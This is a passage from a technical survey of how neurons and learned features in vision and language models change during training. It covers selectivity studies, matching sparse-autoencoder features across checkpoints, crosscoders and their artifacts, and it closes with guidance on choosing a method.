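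The damage done in this period, which they call critical, was reversible. When they switched the penalty off after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, so the lack of early selectivity delayed learning but did not prevent a good final result. The network may also simply be fragile at the start. With an average selectivity of 0.3, the penalty is 6, nearly as large as the classification loss of 6.9 for a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes. A penalty with α = −1 made little difference, and rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also hurt. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property from the start would help show whether learning depends on selectivity itself.

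### Was the network almost linear at first?

Ranadive and colleagues suggest an explanation for the early rise. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. If the network is nearly linear at first, class information that forms in an early layer can pass almost directly to the output, partly through ResNet's skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Selective neurons in early layers would then be a crude shortcut that the network stops relying on once it has learned to use its depth.

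Their evidence comes from centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same images. It is high when images that are alike in one layer are also alike in the other. CKA between module 4 and the last layers was high during the first few epochs and then fell to a low level.

This is only weak support for the explanation because CKA doesn't measure linearity. A strongly nonlinear layer can score high if the skip connection carries most of the signal past it, and a linear layer can score low if it stretches some directions and shrinks others. A more direct test would be to feed the network the average of two images and check whether its output is the average of the two separate outputs, as it would be in a linear network. Repeating this at each checkpoint would show whether selectivity falls when linearity does.

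Results from smaller networks weaken the explanation. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the early rise appeared only in modules 6 and 7. These networks have fewer nonlinear steps between input and output, so if near-linearity were enough to produce selective neurons, the rise should also have appeared in modules 4 and 5. Ranadive and colleagues note that the smaller networks also have far fewer neurons per layer (64 in module 4, compared with 256), which might be why it didn't. They present the whole account as speculation.

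### German neurons that fade and one that stays

A small language model shows a similar early burst. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, looked for neurons in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that distinguish German from English in European Parliament text. For each neuron, they learned a threshold and measured the resulting rule by its F1 score, which combines the share of its "German" labels that are correct with the share of German text it identifies. A perfect rule scores 1, while labeling every example "German" scores 0.67 because half of the examples were German.

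They found 229 neurons that scored above 0.85 at some point in training. Most formed around checkpoint 10, and many had lost much of their accuracy by checkpoint 15. If the numbering covers all of Pythia's published checkpoints from step 0, checkpoints 10 and 15 are steps 512 and 5,000. Neuron 669 in layer 3, however, reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and kept improving up to checkpoint 30, where it scored 0.97.

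To measure how much the model used each neuron, Quirke and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at its average for English text and recorded how much the loss on German text increased. Fixing most of the 229 neurons had no noticeable effect, possibly because a model with many German detectors loses little when it loses one. Fixing neuron 669 increased the loss by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by more than 10% at checkpoint 100. The neuron's F1 score was already near its maximum before most of this growth, so it had learned to detect German early, and later training mainly changed how the rest of the network used it.

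The German neuron, neuron 669, has two known uses. It directly raises the probability of common German tokens, and it works with neurons in later layers that recognise the start of common three-token German sequences and predict the next token. The model could predict these sequences from about checkpoint 10, but switching off neuron 669 at that point made almost no difference. The later neurons came to depend on it gradually over the rest of training.

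The reason for this dependence is unclear, because the model's predictions of the sequences hardly improved as it grew. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the dependence reduces interference from superposition. A neuron for a German sequence might be weakly active on unrelated English text, and requiring the German neuron to be active as well would prevent that. They selected sequences for which the German neuron matters a lot, so the result does not show how common the dependence is.

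The timing of the early burst may also depend on the training settings. The burst coincided with a general drop in loss on both languages, and Quirke and colleagues think this drop could be partly explained by Pythia's learning-rate warm-up, during which the weight updates are gradually made larger. Training runs with different warm-up lengths would show whether the timing of the burst depends on the warm-up.

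### From one language to several

The German neuron kept its meaning while its influence grew. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) studied a change in meaning in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*. They asked whether neurons for a concept such as "earthquake" start out specific to one language and are later shared by several. They used BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with public checkpoints, and checked the main results on a larger BLOOM model and a small model of their own.

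For each of 200 word senses, they collected English sentences with and without the sense and machine-translated them into the other languages. They then ranked the sentences by each MLP neuron's activation and scored the neuron by how consistently the sentences with the sense ranked first. They took the 500 highest-scoring neurons for each sense in each language and counted how many two languages shared.

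The overlap was small at step 1,000, grew substantially by step 100,000 and changed little after that. In the end, any two languages shared about one sixth of their top 500 neurons. BLOOM-560M has roughly 100,000 MLP neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share only about 0.5%. The overlap developed mainly in layers 10 to 17 of the model's 24. At step 1,000, the first layer had more of the top neurons than any other, which suggests that the model was relying on particular words. The untrained model had the same first-layer peak, as expected when only word overlap distinguishes the sentences.

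Riemenschneider and Frank also set the 500 neurons for a concept to their typical values for that concept and had the model generate text from only a start token. With neurons chosen from Spanish sentences about earthquakes, the model wrote mostly in Spanish at step 10,000. At step 400,000 it wrote mostly in English, for instance about earthquakes in Japan. The same neurons thus seem to carry the concept but much less of the language. Riemenschneider and Frank measured the output's language across all 200 concepts but give only examples of its content. English was the most common language in the training data, so the model may have defaulted to it once the chosen neurons no longer specified a language. Neurons chosen from Swahili sentences did not produce a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint.

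Most of these measurements cannot show what happened to a particular neuron, because Riemenschneider and Frank selected a new top 500 at every checkpoint. A Spanish earthquake neuron may have come to respond to other languages, or it may have stopped responding to earthquakes while another neuron started to. One could distinguish these cases by keeping the list from step 10,000 fixed and computing each neuron's score in every language at the later checkpoints.

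### Sharpening under imposed sparsity

Takahashi and colleagues tracked the same coordinate indices throughout. Most layers in their modified language models keep only the 64 largest coordinates of the residual stream, which encourages meanings to line up with individual coordinates. Researchers can then follow the same coordinate across both layers and checkpoints.

Coordinate 894 responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers until about step 1,000 of 20,000, and later in nearly all layers. When Takahashi and colleagues raised its activation in layer 22, the model continued a story with a power plant and a huge engine, which relate to at most one sense of "work". They also report that the lowest token and semantic entropies in that layer fell during training, so the most selective coordinates became more selective.

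Part of this sharpening may come from the training procedure, because the models do not start out sparse. The output of coordinate i is

> y_i = f(x_i) if x_i is among the 64 largest, and α f(x_i) otherwise

where f is the activation function and α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training, or 4,000 steps. Suppose that a coordinate has an activation of 3 on "work" and 0.1 on each of 100 other, equally common words, and is among the 64 largest only on "work". With α = 1, its token entropy is 4.1 nats. With α = 0.5 it is 3.5, and with α = 0 it is zero. The coordinate appears to become perfectly selective even though none of the model's weights have changed.

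The "work" response began to spread beyond the lower layers while α was still falling. At step 1,000, the smaller activations still had 75% of their normal strength. The learning rate was also rising until step 2,000. Changes after step 4,000 are easier to interpret, because the rule is constant from then on and any further fall in entropy must come from the weights. Training a second model with full sparsity from the first step would show how much of the earlier fall the phasing-in caused.

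### Steady behaviour, changing neurons

Two studies from November 2026 followed neuron scores across many checkpoints of larger models, and both found much more change inside the models than their behaviour suggests. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, examined which of the 147,456 MLP neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a programming model, respond to each of 169 elements of Python, such as the `for` loop. The study covered 35 checkpoints between 4 billion and 2 trillion training tokens.

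Wilam's method, which Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, sets out in detail, works as follows for `for`:

1. Generate short programs that contain a `for` loop, and others in which the word "for" appears in a different role, for example inside a comment.
2. Subtract each neuron's average activation on the second set from its average on the first. This removes the response to the word itself.
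3. Express the difference in units of the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code.
4. Call the 5% of neurons with the largest values (7,373 of them) the carriers of the loop.
5. Repeat everything with newly generated surroundings to see how much the result varies by chance.

Two sets of carriers from the same checkpoint overlapped by about 84%, compared with 28% in an untrained model and 5% for random sets. Noise alone therefore makes about 16% of the carriers appear to have been replaced.

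For 16 of the 169 elements, Python's grammar sometimes determines the next token, such as the colon after `for x in y`. The model's loss at these positions had mostly stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, 4% of the way through training. The carriers of all 169 elements kept changing throughout training, although Wilam had predicted that they would settle. Near the end, almost half of the carriers differed between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart. The change slowed over training. It slowed further in a separate branch of the run where the learning rate fell, but the training data changed at the same time, so the cause of the further slowing is unclear.

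Meanwhile, the model came to depend more on its current carriers. At 4 billion tokens, removing them raised the loss at the 16 elements' positions by 0.06 nats more than removing a random set did. This difference grew to 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 nats at the end of training. By then, only 14% of the carriers from 84 billion tokens were still carriers, and Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing that older set from the effect of removing a random one. 57% of departures from the set were followed by a return at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside the set. This suggests that the active set keeps changing but is drawn from a lasting pool of suitable neurons.

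Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with another score in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer is divided into many blocks, called experts, and each token is sent to only a few of them. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the layer's output on text from a given domain, such as medicine or code. The rank correlation between the first and last pretraining checkpoints was only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE, where 1 would mean an identical order. Rankings changed even between checkpoints where the routing of tokens to experts barely changed. From 20 billion training tokens onwards, however, the top neurons overlapped far more between two samples from the same domain than between samples from different domains, so the most important neurons remained specialised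 even though which neurons these were kept changing.

Results differ on whether smaller groups of neurons are more stable, probably more because of how each study chose its neurons than how many it chose. As Wilam recounts, Yao and colleagues traced the neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia models and found that their number fell from 555 to a few dozen, most of which then persisted. Nandan and colleagues found that over 80% of the neurons that recur across different GPT-2 training runs persisted between steps 100,000 and 300,000. But Wang and colleagues found that the 1% of neurons that matter most for a set of facts in OLMo-7B overlapped by at most 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart. Wilam also tried stricter cut-offs, down to the top 1%, and the carriers still kept changing.

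### How the answer depends on layer and score

| Network and layers | Score | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | Match with labelled concepts | Object and part detectors appear after about one pass through the data |
| ResNet-50, modules 4 to 6 | Class selectivity | Rises in the first epoch, then fades |
| ResNet-50, module 7 | Class selectivity | Rises in the first epoch and stays high |
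| Pythia 70M, most early German detectors | F1 for German | Rises early, then fades |
| Pythia 70M, neuron 669 in layer 3 | F1 for German | Sharpens early and stays sharp |
| Pythia 70M, neuron 669 in layer 3 | Ablation effect | Grows long after the neuron has sharpened |
| BLOOM-560M, layers 10 to 17 | Overlap between languages | Grows, mostly before step 100,000 |
| Sparse language model, layer 22 | Token and semantic entropy | The most selective coordinates sharpen, perhaps partly because of the imposed sparsity |
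| OpenCoder-1.5B, all layers | Membership of the top 5% | Keeps changing, more and more slowly |

In image classifiers, depth explains much of the difference. The last layers have to separate the classes, so it makes sense that their neurons stay class-selective. A fall in class selectivity in earlier layers doesn't mean that those neurons became meaningless, since a neuron that detects curves also scores low on class selectivity. None of the language-model studies reports a comparable curve of one selectivity score for every layer of an ordinary model.

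Two reasonable scores for the same neurons can change in opposite directions during training. In OpenCoder, the raw response to a Python element shrank for 148 of the 169 elements. After division by each neuron's usual spread, as in step 3 of the method, the response grew for 144 of them, because the spread also shrank. For example, if a neuron's response falls from 1 to 0.8 while its usual spread falls from 0.5 to 0.2, its standardised response doubles from 2 to 4. Wilam therefore uses raw values to measure the size of a response and standardised values to choose the carriers.

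## Matching directions from one checkpoint to the next

Unlike neurons, the features that a sparse autoencoder finds have no fixed order, and shuffling them doesn't change what the autoencoder computes. If we train one autoencoder on the checkpoint from step 10,000 and another on the checkpoint from step 20,000, feature 1,204 in one has no particular relation to feature 1,204 in the other. To follow a direction through training, researchers have to decide which feature at the later checkpoint, if any, matches a given feature at the earlier one.

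### Same network, different features

If separately trained autoencoders found the same features, matching them would only require reordering. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth MLP of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights (the seed) differed.

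Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

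Only 42% of the features were shared. In a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Adding more autoencoders slowly increased the share of features with a counterpart. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.87 on a detection test. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, and the two features had a similarity of only 0.10.

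The overlap was smaller for larger autoencoders and grew with longer training. The features that were active least often were the least likely to have a counterpart. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the activations, overlapped more than those that keep only the k largest activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model actually uses.

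A missing match between checkpoints is therefore hard to interpret. If we find a feature at step 10,000 but not at step 20,000, it may have disappeared from the network, or the second autoencoder may have divided the same activations differently.

### Matching separate autoencoders by similarity

The most direct method is to accept this problem and match anyway. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did so for two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters:

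1. Train a separate autoencoder at each of seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, for each of four layers.
2. Run the same 20,000 tokens through every checkpoint and record each feature's activations.
3. For two consecutive checkpoints, compute the correlation between the activations of every earlier feature and every later one.
4. Pair the features with the Hungarian algorithm, and accept a pair only if its correlation is at least 0.5.
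5. Treat an accepted pair as one surviving feature, an unmatched earlier feature as a death and an unmatched later feature as a birth.

Comparing activations instead of directions makes sense because the network may rotate its representations between checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues found that activation patterns settled well before directions did, so a rule based on directions would have missed many of the early matches.

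The pairing has to consider all features together. Suppose feature A at the earlier checkpoint has a correlation of 0.9 with feature X and 0.8 with feature Y at the later one, while feature B has 0.85 with X and 0.1 with Y. If we match the most similar pair first, we pair A with X, which leaves B with Y at 0.1. We would then record that B disappeared and Y was new. The Hungarian algorithm maximizes the total correlation, so it pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.65 instead of 1.0, and we record that both features persisted.

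False deaths accumulate over a long series of checkpoints. If a feature that never changes has a 90% chance of being matched at each step, its chance of being matched at all six steps in a series is 0.9⁶, or 53%. A good control is to train two autoencoders with different seeds on the same checkpoint and match their features by the same rule. Because the network is identical, the share of features that fail to match estimates the rate of false births and deaths.

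The method can also leave out rare features. Stecher and colleagues counted a feature as alive only if it was active on at least 0.5% of the sample (100 of 20,000 tokens). This threshold excludes a feature for a subject that comes up once in a thousand tokens, even if the feature's meaning is clear.

### Continuing one autoencoder through training

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need to match features between checkpoints. Its method, SAE-Track, trains an autoencoder on the first checkpoint, then initializes each later checkpoint's autoencoder with the weights of the previous one. Feature 1,204 at one checkpoint, for example, is then a slightly adjusted version of feature 1,204 at the checkpoint before. The researchers can therefore follow a feature by its number, tracking which text activates it and how its direction changes.

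The method relies on the network changing only a little at a time. If the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to the weights) has a length of at most G, and moving the weights by a small distance moves the activations by at most L times that distance, then one training step with learning rate η moves the activations by at most

> η L G

This limit applies to a single step. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the limit between them is 1,000 times looser. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that widely spaced checkpoints make tracking harder.

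Starting each autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's also saves a lot of computation. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Xu and colleagues used the first 33 checkpoints and every fifth one after that. The first autoencoder took 300 million tokens, the next four took 5 million each, and the rest took 15 million each. The total was about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every autoencoder had needed 300 million.

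One of their examples follows a feature for the word "firm". At step 0 it was active on both "a firm threat" and "landscape design firm", but by the end of training the examples that activated it most strongly were all about companies. The network may have narrowed the feature's meaning, or the autoencoder may have reused the slot for a neighbouring feature. Having the same feature number across checkpoints shows that the autoencoder changed step by step, but not that the network kept one feature throughout.

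Starting each autoencoder from the previous one's weights also favours continuity. After a short round of training, a feature may stay near its old direction even if an autoencoder trained from scratch would have learned a different one. Xu and colleagues had a related concern, that early features might use up the dictionary and leave no room for later ones, so they ran the procedure backwards from the final checkpoint. The overall picture was similar, which is good evidence that the forward order did not produce their results. The backward series is still biased towards continuity, because each autoencoder in it also started from its neighbour's weights.

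Their progress measure depends less on the tracking because it uses the autoencoder only to choose tokens. For each feature, they take the 25 tokens that activate it most at the end of training. At every checkpoint, they compute the average similarity among the network's activations on those tokens and subtract the average for random tokens. If the average similarity is 0.3 at one checkpoint and 0.7 at a later one, and stays at 0.2 for random tokens, the measure rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

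The measure can fail when all activations become alike. In early checkpoints of one small GPT-2 model, the similarity of random tokens came close to 1, so the measure fell almost to zero regardless of the feature. Tracking also became unstable in these checkpoints.

### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders to compare layers and models, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adapted them to training checkpoints.

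Let a_t(x) be the network's activations on token x at checkpoint t. The encoder combines the activations from every checkpoint into one set of feature activations:

> f(x) = ReLU(Σ_t E_t a_t(x) + b)

Here E_t is a matrix of encoder weights for checkpoint t, b is a constant vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that checkpoint's activations from the shared f(x):

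> â_t(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) d_i,t + c_t

The vector d_i,t is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t, and c_t is another constant vector. The length of d_i,t, written ‖d_i,t‖, is the decoder norm. Each feature has one activation per token but a separate direction for every checkpoint. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, a crosscoder treats a feature as the same across checkpoints if it is active on the same data, so its direction can change.

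Training minimises the following loss, averaged over tokens:

> loss = Σ_t ‖a_t(x) − â_t(x)‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i,t‖

The left-hand sum measures the reconstruction error. The right-hand sum is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the decoder norm because the crosscoder could otherwise halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

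Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders with up to 98,304 features on 800 million tokens of text, using activations from 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Although each crosscoder shared one dictionary across checkpoints, it reconstructed the activations at each checkpoint about as well as a separate autoencoder with the same settings.

### Why an absent feature's decoder norm approaches zero

Suppose a feature for German text has an activation of 2 on a German word, but at an early checkpoint the network does not yet distinguish German. If the feature's direction at that checkpoint has a length of 0.5, the decoder adds a vector of length 1 that corresponds to nothing in the activations. This raises the squared error by 1 on average and the penalty by λ. Shortening the direction lowers both, so training pushes its length, the decoder norm at that checkpoint, towards zero.

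The penalty also affects features that are present. If a feature contributes a vector of length s to the activations and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length y, the cost is

> (s − y)² + λy

This expression is lowest at y = s − λ/2, or at y = 0 if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 1 shrinks to 0.8 and a contribution of 0.15 shrinks to 0, so the crosscoder would treat a weak feature as absent.

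The penalty also adds up the checkpoints' norms separately, which strengthens the pressure to remove small norms. If a feature has a norm of 1 at one checkpoint and 0.1 at another, the sum is 1.1, and removing the small norm lowers the penalty by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one long vector, √(1² + 0.1²) or 1.005, removing the small norm would lower it by only 0.005. In Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues' *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, only the separate sum produced features exclusive to one of the two models compared.

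Ge and colleagues changed this basic design in two ways. They replaced f_i ‖d_i,t‖ in the penalty with its hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at 1, so the penalty is barely larger for a contribution of 4 than for a contribution of 2. They also switched a feature off at any checkpoint where its activation times its decoder norm was below a learned threshold. Absent features in their crosscoders therefore keep small positive norms instead of falling exactly to zero.

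### One feature at five checkpoints

Suppose a crosscoder trained on five Pythia checkpoints contains a feature with the norms and directions below. The example has only two dimensions to make the directions easy to read, and each direction is scaled to length 1.

| Training step | Rescaled decoder norm | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | (0, 1) |
| 512 | 0.05 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | (1, 0) |
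| 20,000 | 1.0 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 143,000 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The norms are rescaled so that the largest is 1, because multiplying a feature's activations by 10 and dividing all its directions by 10 leaves every reconstruction unchanged (He, Shen and colleagues, *Learning to Read Out*, 2026). Only the shape of the curve is meaningful, so we can't use the norms to conclude that one feature is stronger than another.

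With a threshold of 0.3, the feature emerges between step 512 and step 2,000 and peaks at the step 20,000 checkpoint. We cannot date its emergence more precisely without more checkpoints. Its norm later falls to 0.6, which means the feature contributes less for the same activation. Norms can also change just because the network's activations as a whole grow or shrink during training, so it helps to put every checkpoint's activations on the same scale before training the crosscoder.

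Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3. Here the lifetime is 3 checkpoints. A threshold of 0.7 would reduce it to 2 but wouldn't change when the feature appears to emerge.

A feature's lifetime is the number of checkpoints at which it is present, so it depends on how the checkpoints are spaced. Of the 32 checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used, 20 come before step 10,000, in the first 7% of training. A feature present only at those 20 would have a longer lifetime than one that formed by step 14,000 and lasted to the end, which would be present at 12. Measuring lifetime in training steps avoids this problem, though the checkpoint spacing still limits precision.

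To measure rotation, we take the cosine of the angle between the feature's directions at two checkpoints. For directions of length 1, this is the sum of the products of their coordinates:

- Between steps 2,000 and 20,000 it is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees.
- Between steps 20,000 and 143,000 it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, or 16 degrees.
- Between steps 2,000 and 143,000 it is 0.6, or 53 degrees.

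So the feature's direction changed more before step 20,000 than after it, even though the later period was almost seven times as long. A cosine of 0.6 would indicate a strong resemblance in a real network. In the 768-dimensional residual stream of the smallest model Ge and colleagues studied, the cosine between two random directions is usually within about 0.04 of zero.

The cosine of −0.6 between the directions at steps 512 and 2,000 may not reflect a real rotation, because the norm at step 512 is only 0.05 and the direction there could be mostly noise. Rotation is worth measuring only between checkpoints where the feature is clearly present. Even then, the cosine doesn't distinguish one feature moving relative to the others from all of them rotating together. Comparing the angles between features at each checkpoint would separate these cases.

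### What the linear-probe check establishes

All of this assumes that the decoder norm measures how strongly a feature is present. Ge and colleagues tested this assumption with linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations and convert it into a probability. For each of a crosscoder's 6,144 features, they trained one probe per checkpoint to predict, from that checkpoint's activations alone, whether the feature was active. They then compared the probes' errors with the decoder norms.

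The correlation between a feature's decoder norm and its probe error averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across features. Where a feature's norm was high, a probe could usually read it from the activations more accurately. This is evidence against the worry that crosscoders often hide weak features, because a feature that was present but had lost its decoder norm would combine a low norm with a low probe error, which would weaken the correlation.

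The check supports using the norm as a guide to how easily a linear classifier can read the feature at each checkpoint. It does not show that the network uses the feature, or that a person's description of it is right. It is also not fully independent of the crosscoder, because the probes' labels come from the crosscoder's activations, which combine information from all the checkpoints. The result is an average, so the norms could still be misleading for a minority of features.

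### Adding causal importance

To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers measure its effect on a particular task. Take the sentence "The teachers near the desk", for which the next word should be "are" and not "is". Let m be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Ge and colleagues replace the activations at one layer with the crosscoder's reconstruction plus whatever error remains, so that m becomes a function of the feature activations. The attribution score of feature i is then

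> f_i × (∂m / ∂f_i)

The derivative is the change in m per unit of the feature's activation. If the activation is 2 and the derivative is 0.5, the score is 1, which estimates how much m would fall if we switched the feature off. A single backward pass gives every feature's score, so we don't need to ablate the features one by one. The derivative differs between checkpoints because the feature's direction and the later layers both change.

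For tasks with matched pairs of sentences, Ge and colleagues replace f_i with the difference between the feature's activations on the two sentences. If a plural feature activates at 3 on "The teachers near the desk" and 0 on "The teacher near the desk", the difference is 3. A classroom feature that is equally active on both sentences gets a score of zero, however much it contributes to the model's output.

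The simple score is wrong when an effect saturates. Suppose m rises one-for-one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2, the derivative is zero, so the score is zero, even though switching the feature off would lower m by 1. Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the derivative at several points between zero and the actual activation. Ge and colleagues use ten evenly spaced points, which in this example are 0, 0.2 and so on up to 1.8. The derivative is 1 at half of them, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the drop in m.

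They checked the scores by ablation. On most of their tasks, removing a few tens of the highest-scoring features destroyed the model's performance, and keeping only those features restored it. The exception was a task in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top features also hurt performance on that task, but keeping only those features was not enough to restore it.

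Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, turned such scores into a measure of when a feature matters. They define a feature's indirect effect (IE) as the change in log p(wrong answer) − log p(correct answer) when one sets the feature to zero, so a positive value means that the feature was helping. They estimate it at each checkpoint with integrated gradients. For two checkpoints, the relative indirect effect (RelIE) is

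> RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A value near 0 means that the feature matters mainly at the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means that it matters mainly at the later one. The three-checkpoint version divides each absolute effect by the sum of all three, so effects of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12 give (0.1, 0.3, 0.6).

They applied this to 1-billion-parameter models from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families, choosing checkpoints around jumps in accuracy or changes in the activations. In a Pythia crosscoder covering 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, a feature for the word piece "man" had a RelIE of (0.52, 0.01, 0.46). It mattered for subject-verb agreement at the first and last checkpoints but hardly at all at the middle one.

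RelIE discards the size and sign of the effects. A feature with effects of 2 and 2 has a RelIE of 0.5, the same as one with effects of 0.01 and 0.01. Bayazit and colleagues limit this problem by examining only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. Effects of −0.5 and 0.5 also give 0.5, although the feature hurt performance at one checkpoint and helped at the other. Reporting the original effects alongside RelIE would make such reversals visible.

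### False births and split features

A crosscoder can make a feature seem new at a checkpoint when it already existed earlier. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder with the standard L1 penalty found 3,176 features with almost no decoder norm in the base model, but most of them were not specific to the chat model.

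Two faults in the loss can cause this, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. In complete shrinkage, a feature contributes weakly to one model, and the penalty removes it from that model, as in the calculation with λ above. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared feature as two or more exclusive ones. Suppose that a feature has an activation of 1 and a norm of 1 in both models. If the crosscoder represents it as one shared feature, the penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. If the crosscoder splits it into two exclusive features that are active on the same text, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared version.

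To detect these faults, they find the multiple of a feature's chat-model direction that best fits the base model's activations, do the same for the chat model's activations, and divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Computing the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and its leftover error shows which fault is responsible, because shrinkage leaves the feature in the error and decoupling puts it in the reconstruction.

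Their remedy, BatchTopK, keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of text. It also drops the penalty on norms, so training no longer favors shrinking weak directions, and splitting a feature in two uses two of the limited activations instead of one. Most of the features that this crosscoder assigned to the chat model passed the test. Decoder norms also became a better guide to causal importance. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations to imitate the chat model. The half that the norms ranked as most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions early in the reply, while the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by norm did not help identify the causally important ones.

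In a study of checkpoints, the same faults would make features seem to emerge later than they did. Bayazit and colleagues use the standard L1 penalty, so their crosscoders carry this risk. RelIE does not remove it, because if the penalty has reduced a feature's direction at an early checkpoint to zero, the feature's estimated effect there is also zero. Ge and colleagues' penalty levels off for strong contributions but still penalizes weak ones. The ratio test uses a direction from one model to search the other, so it could miss a feature at the earlier checkpoint if the feature rotated during training. A new linear probe trained at that checkpoint would be a safer check.

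Features can also split over time. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long passages of repeated text, each present during a different stretch of training. Viewed separately, their curves suggest that the network twice lost a feature and gained a new one, but it had some version of the same feature throughout. Larger dictionaries produced more such splits, mainly among features that are active often. One way to look for splits is to check whether a feature's direction just before it disappears is close to that of another feature that appears at about the same time.

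Rare and short-lived features are at a disadvantage because the dictionary has limited room, and a feature present at only three of the 32 checkpoints can reduce the error only at those three. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied this competition using artificial data for two models. When the dictionary was much larger than the number of true features, exclusive features, which exist in only one model, looked normal. When room was scarce, they were active more often than shared ones, apparently because a slot had to cover more of the data to justify using it. In real models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. Reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared use, with a much lower penalty, made the exclusive ones easier to interpret. This helps with exclusive features, but the dictionary will still have few examples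 from which to learn a feature that is active on one token in ten million.

The number of weights in a crosscoder grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, because each checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder. The largest crosscoder that Ge and colleagues trained on the 160-million-parameter Pythia has about 4.8 billion weights (98,304 features × 768 dimensions × 2 × 32 checkpoints), 30 times as many as the model itself, and it covers a single layer. Separate autoencoders with equally large dictionaries would need the same number of weights. But a crosscoder has to train on all the checkpoints together, so adding a checkpoint later means retraining the crosscoder.

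To reduce the amount of data needed, He and colleagues apply a crosscoder to weights instead of activations. They use the unembedding matrix, which converts a model's final vector into a score for each token. The crosscoder reconstructs its rows, one per token, at 32 checkpoints. This requires no text and covers rare tokens as well as common ones. The resulting features describe how the model turns its final vector into predictions, so they can't show when earlier layers began to represent something.

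### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the property is known in advance and how many checkpoints one needs:

- If we already have labelled examples of the property, such as German and English sentences, a linear probe at each checkpoint is enough. It needs no dictionary, and the probe at step 0 provides a baseline.
- To discover unknown features across a few checkpoints, a crosscoder is the best starting point. BatchTopK is safer than an L1 penalty, and a probe should confirm any birth that matters to the argument.
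- For a long series of checkpoints, or a model that is still training, SAE-Track is cheaper and can simply continue when a new checkpoint arrives. We should look at the activating text again wherever a feature's direction turns sharply.
- If separate autoencoders already exist, matching them by their activations avoids retraining. The result needs a control with two seeds at the same checkpoint.
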